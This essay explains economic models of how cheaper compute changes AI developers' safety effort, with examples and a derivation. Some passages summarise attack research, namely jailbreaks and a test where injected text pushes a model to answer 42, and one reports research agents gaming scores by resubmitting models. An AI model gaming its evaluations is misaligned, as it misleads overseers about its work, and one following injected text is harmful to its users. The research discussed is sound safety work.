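# How falling compute costs affect AI safety effort when safety gets harder with capability

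## Compute, safety work and competition between developers

Compute is the computing work, done on specialised chips, that companies use to build, test and run AI systems. Developers use part of it to make their systems more capable and part to make them safe. There is a small body of economic work on how a fall in the price of compute affects safety. Cheaper compute lowers the cost of both safety work and capability. If more capable systems need more safety work, the extra safety work a developer buys may still be less than its systems need.

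In a hypothetical example, two rival developers each spend $100 million a year on compute. A unit costs $1, and each developer puts 80 million units into capability and 20 million into safety. Then the price halves, so the same budget buys 200 million units. A developer could keep capability work at 80 million units and do six times as much safety work, or keep safety work at 20 million units and put 180 million into capability. It could also double both, or leave both unchanged and save $50 million. Its choice depends partly on what it expects its rival to do, and whether the result is safer depends on how much harder the new system is to make safe.

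### What developers use compute for

Leading AI companies spend heavily on compute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than on anything else, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute among three uses: capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods; safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm; and serving customers by answering their questions and writing their code. All three run on the same chips, so compute used for one is unavailable to the other two. Gan's reference case assumes a split of 50 per cent for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers, which is not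 based on measurement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute in finer categories, from the first large training run through evaluation and experiments to the models a company runs for its own staff.

Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that safety research done in good faith can also make a model more capable.

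Whether one counts safety effort as an amount or as a share also matters. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a developer that holds its safety share at 5 per cent does twice as much safety work half a year later. A fixed amount of safety compute becomes a smaller share as total compute grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If "secured" meant the chips running in 2023, a fifth of that stock was a little over 1 per cent of OpenAI's capacity two years later.

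### Three things people call a falling cost

"AI is getting cheaper" can mean that the compute price, usually written r, is falling. A chip maker or cloud provider charges less for the same calculation, so a developer can buy more computation with the same money, whatever it uses the chips for.

It can also mean that algorithms have improved, so that a developer needs fewer operations to get the same result. In this case r does not change. The effect on safety depends on which work the new method helps. If it halves the computation needed to train a capable model but does nothing for testing it, capability becomes cheaper relative to safety. A better testing method would have the opposite effect.

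Falling compute costs can also mean that a given level of capability costs less, which is the change customers tend to notice. This cost depends on both the price of an operation and the number of operations needed. If the price halves and a better algorithm needs a third of the operations, the same result costs a sixth as much. What customers pay also depends on how the seller sets its prices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports a company claim that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40 per cent against Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. That figure is not enough to work out the price of a chip-hour. Developers can also spend more in total while the cost per task falls, and Anthropic's half-year compute bill had nearly quadrupled in a year.

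### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one, or the performance lost by making the system safe. Performance here means how capable a developer's system is, and therefore how well it competes with rival systems.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model how compute prices affect developers' choices. They take the term "alignment tax" from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and define it as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values over an equivalent unaligned one. Christiano seems to have used the term narrowly. He posted the talk's overview slide in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), where Rohin Shah explained in a comment that the slide's "alignment tax" meant the extra technical cost of safety. Shah added that the slide applies the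 tax only to alignment, meaning the work of getting a system to try to do what people want, and not to the work of making the system competent. Jensen and colleagues use the term more loosely, for whatever performance a developer gives up by investing in safety.

Suppose an unsafe system takes 100 million units of compute and an equally capable safe one takes 120 million. At $1 a unit, the safety tax is $20 million. If the price halves, the tax falls to $10 million, but the safe system still needs 20 per cent more compute. A careful developer therefore remains at the same relative disadvantage to a careless one with the same budget.

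The tax need not be positive. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Few people will buy a car that is capable but dangerous, so developers have a commercial reason to make it safe as well as capable. The problem arises when buyers can't see the danger, or when it harms someone else.

### Why a developer spends too little on safety

A safety measure might cost $200 million and lower the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, including $100 billion to the developer, the measure is worth $1 billion to everyone combined, five times its cost, but only $100 million to the developer, half its cost. A developer that considers only its own finances would therefore reject the measure, even if it estimated the risk accurately.

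An externality is damage that a decision-maker ignores because it falls on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the idea to the speed of development. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out the stakes of all of them, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. Gan separates this from a second force, the contest for commercial leadership, which would push labs to hurry even if each bore the whole risk itself. In Gan's calibration, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing labs and labs under a common rule, or 44 per cent when the assumed danger is lower. Both percentages are averages over the order in which Gan removes the two forces. They rest on a scenario whose inputs are largely judgments and assumptions, so they are a reason to take the contest seriously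 rather than measurements of its effect.

There is a little experimental evidence on competition between developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose in each round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. Unsafe choices raised only the player's own risk of a setback, so the game had no externality. People still often chose Unsafe, even where the risk could reach 90 per cent.

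The two researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Behaviour did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, and a player's taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices. In later exploratory regressions on 338 participants, players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions, and the paper's title relies on this weaker result. The behaviour of participants in a game is also weak evidence of how the board of an AI company would act.

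### A race with a prize for finishing first

Economists predict the outcome of such a contest by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out the equilibria of a very simple AI race, and much later work builds on their paper.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins, so a large µ means that capability matters more than skimping on safety. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

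Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, and one team shaves a sliver ε off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is that the system is now more likely to fail if the team was going to win anyway, which happens one time in n, so the loss is ε/n. The two balance at

s = µ / (en),

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

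With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of s = 0.5. If both teams start at full safety (s = 1), each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team drops to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, it wins about 60 per cent of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.54, so each team has a reason to cut safety. At 0.5, neither team gains by changing its level alone, because moving to 0.4 or 0.6 would lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. Each team's expected payoff is then half what it would be if both had stayed at full safety, and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent.

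Better information increases the risk. With the same numbers, the probability of disaster rises to two thirds if every team can see every team's capability, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

A change in the price of compute has no effect in this model, though, because developers don't buy anything. Luck determines a team's capability, and safety work sets the team back in the race but costs no money. Jensen and colleagues instead let developers buy compute at a price r and divide it between safety and performance.

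### Risk compensation

In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe started from a different question. They asked why the AI systems on the market might be as risky as ever some years after researchers had found a cheap way to align many systems and told every company and government about it. The group Modeling Cooperation turned the paper into an interactive web app.

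The safety-performance trade-off model includes a curve showing the most performance a developer can get at each level of safety. Suppose a system with a performance score of 100 carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and a breakthrough cuts that risk to 5 per cent. The developer can keep the score at 100 and take the lower risk, or it can build a system that scores 130, accept a 10 per cent risk again, and beat a rival who stayed at 100. If every developer builds the higher-scoring system, the whole safety gain goes into performance.

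This is risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation argue that it usually offsets only part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets, whereas competition between AI companies can cancel the whole benefit of a safety improvement. In some versions of the model total risk even rises, but only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule determines who wins. The group considers this very unlikely in practice.

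The exception is a developer already so close to the limit of what it can build that more performance is prohibitively expensive. It doesn't trade extra safety for more performance, so every safety improvement lowers the risk. Small safety advances may therefore help most with developers who were reckless to begin with. They could fail to reduce the risk from moderately careful developers, who were limiting performance for safety's sake and now feel free to raise it. How much real companies would offset safety gains in this way depends on how much they are holding back, which the model takes as given.

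Cheaper compute resembles such a breakthrough in that a developer can afford more safety work. But it also loosens the limit on performance, so a developer who previously couldn't trade the extra safety for higher performance now can.

### More safety effort, less safety

Elasticities measure how much safety and performance respond to extra compute. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one per cent. Gan assumes an elasticity of one half between research compute and the pace of research, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace.

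The two developers might each respond to the halved price of compute by doubling both their safety work and their performance work. If safety and performance each have an elasticity of one half with respect to the compute used for them, performance rises by 41 per cent, and the doubled safety effort would by itself raise safety by 41 per cent. But if more capable systems are harder to make safe, with a safety difficulty exponent (θ) of 2, each one per cent of extra performance reduces safety by about two per cent when safety effort stays the same. The rise in performance would then halve safety on its own, and the combined effect is 29 per cent less safety than before.

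Jensen and colleagues measure a developer's safety as the odds that it does not cause a disaster. If those odds were 9 to 1 before the price fell, they are now about 6.4 to 1, so the developer's chance of avoiding a disaster has fallen from 90 per cent to 86. With two such developers and independent risks, aggregate safety, the probability that neither causes a disaster, falls from 81 per cent to 75, even though each does twice as much safety work as before.

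With θ at 0.5, the same doubling would have made both systems safer. With θ at 2, aggregate safety would rise to about 86 per cent if both developers halved all their work, including safety work.

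## When compute gets cheaper for everyone

The last example assumed that both developers doubled all their work when the price halved. But a developer that pays less for compute can choose any mix of safety and performance, and its rivals pay less too. Jensen and colleagues built their model to find which mix competing developers would choose at a given compute price, and how safe the result would be.

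### How compute becomes safety and performance

Each developer in the model buys compute at a price of r per unit. It uses an amount Xₚ to improve performance and an amount Xₛ to improve safety. Performance, p, is

p = B · Xₚ^β

and safety, s, is

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ).

A and B stand for how good a developer's methods are. Doubling B doubles the performance a developer gets from the same chips. The exponents α and β are the elasticities of safety and performance with respect to compute, and θ is the safety difficulty exponent.

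Because s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, the probability of avoiding one is s/(1 + s).

These formulas cover the performance a developer gets from compute. They leave out performance that comes from deciding how to use a finished system. For example, Jensen and colleagues describe a self-driving mode that a carmaker could enable only on highways or on city streets as well. Including city streets makes the mode more useful and more dangerous, but requires no extra training compute.

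### What each developer stands to win and lose

A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance, p/Σp. If one developer has a performance of 3 and its only rival has 1, their chances are 75 and 25 per cent. A developer that is behind always has some chance of winning, unlike in the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, where the team with the highest score always won.

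The winner gets a prize worth 1, and the model counts all other money in units of that prize. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and each developer pays a disaster cost, d. With d = 1, a disaster costs each developer as much as winning would have brought it. When every developer can cause a disaster, a developer with winning chance q expects a net payoff of

u = σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (Xₛ + Xₚ),

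where σ is aggregate safety. The three terms are the expected prize, the expected cost of a disaster and the compute bill.

Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In their main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, and the risks are independent, so aggregate safety, σ, is the product of the developers' individual probabilities of being safe. In the alternative, only the winner can cause a disaster, and σ is the average of those probabilities, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. Suppose one developer's system is 90 per cent safe, the other's is 50 per cent safe, and they are equally likely to win. Aggregate safety is then 45 per cent in the main version and 70 per cent in the alternative. The main version seems to fit accidents in training or internal testing better, because these could happen at a lab that never releases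 a product. The alternative fits dangers that appear only when a system is widely used.

In both versions, safety work also protects rivals, so each developer has a reason to spend too little on it.

The compute model has no simple formula for its equilibrium, so Jensen and colleagues searched for it by computer. Their program starts from a guess at everyone's choices, works out each developer's best reply to the others, and repeats until the choices stop changing. The choices aren't guaranteed to settle, but the authors report that the method works well in practice. The number of developers is fixed, so a change in price can't attract new companies or drive any out.

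### The condition for cheaper compute to reduce safety

Claim 1 of the paper implies that when developers are identical, a lower compute price reduces aggregate safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If compute improves safety and performance equally well (α = β), the threshold is θ = 1.

To see where the condition comes from, multiply both Xₛ and Xₚ by the same number, c. The extra safety work multiplies s by c^α. Performance rises by a factor of c^β, which multiplies s by c^(−θβ). Together they multiply s by

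c^(α − θβ).

Safety improves only if α is greater than θβ, which is the same as θ being less than α/β.

To keep s constant, a developer must increase its safety compute by θβ/α per cent for every one per cent increase in its performance compute. If the elasticities α and β are equal and θ is 2, safety compute must rise by two per cent for each one per cent rise in performance compute. A developer that used ten times the performance compute would then need a hundred times the safety compute.

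This condition is easy to get backwards. Safety falls as the price rises when safety responds more strongly to safety spending than to performance spending, but one sentence in the paper's introduction states that safety rises with the price in this case. Claim 1, the algebra below it and the abstract are correct. Jensen's tutorial on the model, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, also gives the correct rule. However, safety compute needs to grow faster than performance compute when θ is above α/β, not below it as a sentence after the rule states.

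In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his short summary of the paper, Jensen suggests that the result reframes the idea that slowing AI development may improve safety. The parallel is loose because the model doesn't include time. Instead, expensive compute makes systems less capable, and when θ is high, the safety gained from lower capability makes up for the lost safety work.

### How much depends on the two elasticities

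Safety research needs people as well as chips. Jensen and colleagues leave people out partly to keep the results easy to interpret. They also argue that compute is especially important in deep learning, and that a company can adjust its chip purchases to a price change more easily than it can adjust its hiring to a wage change. But leaving people out could affect whether cheaper compute raises or lowers safety. If researchers' time is the main bottleneck in safety work, extra compute does little for safety and α is small. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.5, the dividing line drops from 1 to 0.4, so cheaper compute reduces safety even when θ is only 0.5.

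AI systems that do research could raise α, since they turn compute into something like researchers' time. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine AI agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem. They recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. But this was one project, chosen by the company that sells the agents, and it had a numerical score, which much safety work lacks. Agents that can do safety research can presumably do capability research too, which would raise β, so the dividing line rises only if automation helps safety more.

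The power law assumption also matters. A long series of experiments with neural networks supports it for performance, although Jensen and colleagues note that adding compute without more data is an inefficient way to scale. They acknowledge that there is far less research on safety, and cite two papers that found power laws on some safety benchmarks. If returns to safety compute shrink faster than a power law allows, for example because developers run out of cheap automated tests, α falls as developers use more of it. With β = 0.5 and θ = 0.75, an α of 0.5 puts the dividing line at 1, and cheaper compute improves safety. If α then drops to 0.25, the dividing line falls to 0.5, and a further price cut would probably reduce safety. So even if past price cuts improved safety, the next one might not.

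### A proof for two identical developers

Jensen and colleagues tested Claim 1 but did not prove it. They computed the model's equilibrium at a finite set of parameter values, mostly those that seemed most plausible, and accepted the claim because it held every time. They describe their claims as robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results.

The scaling argument isn't a proof either, because developers don't have to increase both kinds of work equally. If cheaper compute makes their systems more dangerous, they might shift enough compute into safety to cancel the added danger. The derivation below, which is original and not from the paper, shows that two identical developers with independent risks don't shift enough to do this.

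It helps to count money instead of compute. Write mₛ and mₚ for what a developer spends on safety and performance, so that Xₛ = mₛ/r and Xₚ = mₚ/r. Putting these into the formula for safety gives

s = (A/B^θ) · r^(θβ − α) · mₛ^α · mₚ^(−θβ).

The price no longer affects the bill, which is mₛ + mₚ. It doesn't affect who wins either, because a price cut for everyone multiplies every developer's performance by the same number and leaves their shares unchanged. The price now matters only through the factor r^(θβ − α), which has the same effect as a change in A, the quality of safety methods. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, cutting the price to a quarter affects safety as much as making everyone's safety research half as productive. With θ = 0.5, the same price cut is equivalent to making that research 41 per cent more productive.

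The same formula covers better algorithms. A better method for safety work raises A, and therefore s, for any given spending. A better method for capability work raises B, which reduces s whenever θ is above 0. Cheaper compute helps both kinds of work at once, so its effect on s depends on α/β, unlike that of a capability breakthrough.

What remains is how developers respond. In equilibrium, neither of them can gain by spending slightly more or less on anything. If one adds one per cent to its safety compute, its s rises by α per cent and aggregate safety by α/(1 + s) per cent. Avoiding a disaster is worth ½ + d to it, since it has an even chance of the prize and escapes the disaster cost. The gain must equal the extra cost, so

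r · Xₛ = α · σ · (½ + d) / (1 + s).

Adding one per cent to performance compute raises its chance of winning by β/4 percentage points, and that is worth something only if no disaster happens. It also makes a disaster more likely. Balancing both effects against the cost gives

r · Xₚ = β · σ · [¼ − θ · (½ + d) / (1 + s)].

Substituting these two conditions into the formula for s, and taking logarithms, leaves one equation that links safety to the price:

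ln s + α · ln(1 + s) + (θβ − α) · ln σ + θβ · ln[¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)] = (θβ − α) · ln r + constant.

Here σ = (s/(1 + s))². The slope of the left side with respect to s is

(1 − 2α)/s + 3α/(1 + s) + 2θβ/(s(1 + s)),

plus a further term from the square bracket, which is never negative. If α is at most ½ and θ is not negative, the slope is always positive, so s can only rise when the right side rises. When θ is greater than α/β, the right side rises with the price, and so does safety. When θ is smaller, both fall as the price rises. When the two are equal, the price has no effect.

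The argument requires an interior equilibrium, in which developers buy some compute for each purpose. The limit on α is stricter than necessary. For α between ½ and 1, the result still holds if s is at least ½, meaning each system has at least a one-in-three chance of avoiding a disaster. The same steps work when only the winner can cause a disaster, with (1 + d)/2 in place of ½ + d and s/(1 + s) for σ. The slope is then positive for any α up to 1.

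### A fourfold price cut

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, A is 10, B is 1 and d is 1, and that the price falls from 1 to 0.25. Solving the two conditions at each price, with independent risks, gives these results for three values of θ:

| θ | Safety compute grows | Growth needed to keep safety constant | Share of compute spent on safety | Aggregate safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 61% → 52% | 0.73 → 0.78 |
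| 1 | 4-fold | 4-fold | 52% → 52% | 0.83 → 0.83 |
| 2 | 5.1-fold | 8.7-fold | 29% → 41% | 0.926 → 0.905 |

With θ at 2, each developer spends 11 per cent less money after the price cut but buys 3.6 times as much compute. It buys 5.1 times as much for safety and 3 times as much for performance, so safety's share of its compute grows. But its system's performance is now 72 per cent higher, and keeping the system as safe as the old one would have taken 8.7 times as much safety compute as before. The chance of a disaster therefore rises from 7.4 to 9.5 per cent.

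Both developers are worse off too, with each one's expected payoff falling from 0.30 to 0.28. Each still has an even chance of winning, because its rival's performance has risen by just as much, and the money saved on compute doesn't make up for the higher risk.

When θ is 0.5, the price cut instead makes each system safer. Developers put most of the extra compute into performance, but safety compute still grows by more than the better-performing system needs.

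If only the winner can cause a disaster, aggregate safety with θ at 2 falls from 0.953 to 0.937, a slightly smaller drop. In either version the effect is modest for such a large price cut. The values of A, B and d are invented, so the example shows how the mechanism works but not how much real safety is at stake. Only the changes within each row of the table are meaningful. Comparing rows does not show that a higher θ makes AI safer, because performance is below 1 in these units, and raising a number below 1 to a larger negative power gives a bigger result.

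### Why the safety share is a poor guide

In the table, the share of compute spent on safety rises when safety falls and falls when safety rises. This isn't peculiar to the numbers in the example. Dividing the first equilibrium condition by the second gives

Xₛ/Xₚ = α(½ + d) / (β · [(1 + s)/4 − θ(½ + d)]).

The right side gets smaller as s gets larger. If only the price changes, and safety changes as a result, the safety share and the level of safety always move in opposite directions. Developers spend a larger share on safety because their systems have become more dangerous, so extra safety work does more to protect the prize and avoid the disaster cost. With θ at 2 and the price at a hundredth of its original level, developers would devote 74 per cent of their compute to safety, and the amount of compute used for safety would be 175 times what it was before. Aggregate safety would still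 fall from 0.926 to 0.86.

Cheaper compute makes safety harder to achieve, and developers respond with more care, but that care offsets only part of the damage. Their response is the reverse of the risk compensation described in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*.

The amount of safety compute isn't a better guide, because it rises in every row of the table, including the one where safety falls. To judge whether the safety work was enough, an outsider would also need to know how much more capable the systems had become and how large θ is.

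Companies have nevertheless begun to publish the share of compute they devote to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements meant to help the public follow AI development. Anthropic devoted roughly 6 per cent of its research compute to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 per cent. The company calls these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. If the overall share rose to 12 per cent next year, that could mean that Anthropic had grown more careful at a given level of danger, or that its models had become harder to make safe.

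By contrast, a rule that forces developers to spend a larger share of their compute on safety raises s for any non-negative θ, if total compute stays the same. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Such a rule would probably help, but perhaps less than one might expect. In Gan's scenario of three racing labs, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Common limits on the share of compute for capability research reduce it to 4.1 per cent. These probabilities come from an assumed scenario, so the gap between the two policies is more informative than either number.

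Holding the safety share constant can also be worse than letting developers adjust it. The model assumes that developers weigh the gain from each unit of safety work against its cost. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* questions whether developers choose safety measures this way. If the two developers instead kept their budgets and their 29 per cent safety share when the price fell to a quarter, with θ at 2, they would quadruple both kinds of work. This would halve s, and aggregate safety would fall to 0.86 instead of 0.905. With θ at 0.5, keeping the budget and share fixed would do slightly better than adjusting them, at about 0.80 instead of 0.78. Developers who optimise therefore dampen the effect of a price cut on safety, whether the cut lowers safety or raises it.

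### How far safety can fall

When θ is greater than α/β, each price cut reduces safety, but not without limit. The second equilibrium condition requires the square bracket to be positive, because a developer can't buy a negative amount of compute. As the price approaches zero, the bracket shrinks towards zero and s falls towards

θ(2 + 4d) − 1.

With θ at 2 and d at 1, this floor is 11. Each system then has a 92 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, and aggregate safety is 0.84. Even developers with free compute stop increasing performance at this point, because the better chance of winning would no longer make up for the higher risk of losing the prize and incurring the disaster cost.

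The floor therefore depends on how much a disaster harms the developers themselves. If d is 0, they lose only the prize, the floor drops to 3 and aggregate safety could fall to 0.56. If d is 5, aggregate safety can't fall below 0.955. The formula leaves out damage to anyone else, so the floor would be the same if a disaster did a thousand times more harm to the public. When θ and d are small, the formula can give a negative number, and then there is no floor and s falls towards zero. When θ is below α/β, s instead rises as compute gets cheaper, and a disaster becomes almost impossible once compute is nearly free.

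Part of this depends on the prize staying the same size, but cheaper compute could also enlarge the market for AI, and so the reward for winning. Doubling the prize has the same effect in the model as halving both the compute price and the disaster cost, since only their size relative to the prize matters. With θ at 2 and the actual compute price unchanged, doubling the prize reduces aggregate safety from 0.926 to 0.894. It also lowers the floor, because a given disaster cost is less of a deterrent. If θ is below α/β, the two effects work in opposite directions, because relatively cheaper compute improves safety while a relatively smaller disaster cost reduces it. Jensen and colleagues point out a related limit of the fixed prize, which is that real developers may value more advanced AI, or getting it sooner, even without any competition.

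The model also has only one period. Every developer makes all its choices at once, and safety work done before a price cut has no effect afterward. Jensen and colleagues suggest extending the model to several periods. In Gan's models, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that also protects later, more capable systems. A developer with such a stock would already have some safety knowledge when compute got cheaper, but it might also have less time to build the stock.

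## Does safety get harder as systems become more capable?

Under Claim 1, the effect of a price cut depends on whether θ is greater than α/β. But Jensen and colleagues don't estimate any of the three exponents, and no one else seems to have published an estimate of the ratio. Existing experiments address narrower questions, such as how much extra compute helps a model resist attacks and whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones.

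### What one would have to measure

Measuring the ratio would take two experiments. In the first, researchers would train several models with increasing amounts of compute, do the same amount of safety work on each, and record how quickly safety falls. The percentage fall for each one per cent of extra training compute is θβ, so they wouldn't need to measure performance separately. In the second, they would measure α by keeping the model fixed and varying the safety compute. Cheaper compute helps if α is larger than θβ.

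Safety is hard to measure. In the compute model, it means the odds of avoiding a disaster, which researchers can't estimate from past disasters because none have happened. They usually measure something else, such as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a model to break its rules or give a wrong answer. A model can do well on this measure and still become more dangerous, for instance if each successful attack does more harm.

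Jensen and colleagues cite two papers for their safety power law, Askell et al. (2021) and Bai et al. (2022). A curve of benchmark results against compute gives α only if all the extra compute went into safety. If it went into building a larger model, the curve also includes the effect of the added capability on the score.

### Longer reasoning and resistance to attacks

Reasoning models reason in text before they answer, and a developer can pay for more reasoning on each request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini models against attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to make it answer 42 instead. In many of the tests, the attack success rate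 fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although the researchers had not trained it against these attacks.

Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers could often word a harmful request so that it didn't clearly break the policy, and longer reasoning didn't prevent this.

Longer reasoning also makes the models better at ordinary tasks, which Zaremba and colleagues rightly count as an advantage over defences that make a model less useful. But because the extra compute improves safety and performance at once, the experiment can't separate α from β, and its results don't necessarily mean that α is high.

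The benefit also depends on earlier safety work. In the OpenAI tests with doctored images, the attack success rate started at 46 per cent and was still 39 per cent at the highest level of reasoning shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that reasoning can't stop an attack that has already distorted the model's reading of the image. They told three image-reading models, which had received different amounts of training against attacks, to ignore any text in the picture. The instruction made the model with the most training of this kind much harder to attack, made little lasting difference to the middle one, and made the one with none easier to attack. In their other tests, extra compute also helped most when a model was already robust.

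α can even be negative. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer. But when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

### Cheaper safety classifiers

Developers also use separate classifiers to screen requests and answers for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but raised compute costs by 23.7 per cent. The next generation raises them by only about 1 per cent and refuses fewer harmless requests.

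In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the old classifiers with one that reads an answer together with the request, which took 50 per cent more compute. Hired attackers then found 0.009 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, down from 0.019. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of about 1.8, but the new classifier differed in design as well as compute, and the two rates rest on only 2 and 13 vulnerabilities respectively.

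They then added a first classifier that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive one. Together with other efficiency gains, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 with almost the same vulnerability rate. In the final version, the first check reuses calculations the main model has already made, and the whole system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the classifier that needed 50 per cent more.

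These savings raise A, the quality of safety methods. But they don't show how much safety a developer gains by doubling the compute for the same method, so they are weak evidence of whether the next cut in compute prices will help or hurt.

Expensive safety measures needn't make the whole system expensive. A check that makes an action 100 times as costly adds about 10 per cent to the total cost if a developer uses it on one action in a thousand. The developer still has to know which actions are dangerous, and Anthropic's classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

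### Automated alignment research

AI agents that do safety research could raise α. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested such agents on ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and compared scores.

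For all ten problems, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The comparison favours the agents, though, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

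The experiment more relevant to future systems used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. However, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the result is little evidence of what happens when the gap is large.

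This suggests that α is higher than it was when safety research depended mostly on people, at least for problems with a good automatic test. Chen and colleagues worry that it won't stay high. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial was short, but some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Testing for those would take many long runs, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

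Monitoring also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but undetected errors would be a more serious problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer would then overestimate how much its research had improved safety.

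### Robustness in larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing both sides of the ratio. They trained models of very different sizes to sort text (for example, into spam and ordinary email), then attacked them by adding to the text a short string of characters chosen to cause a wrong answer.

Model size had no consistent effect on attack success when models weren't trained against attacks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, making the model more than 50 times larger raised the attack success rate. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference. So θ would be negative for film reviews, positive over part of the size range for spam, and about zero for word lengths.

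Howe and colleagues then trained the models on examples of successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer rounds of this training to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round took more compute.

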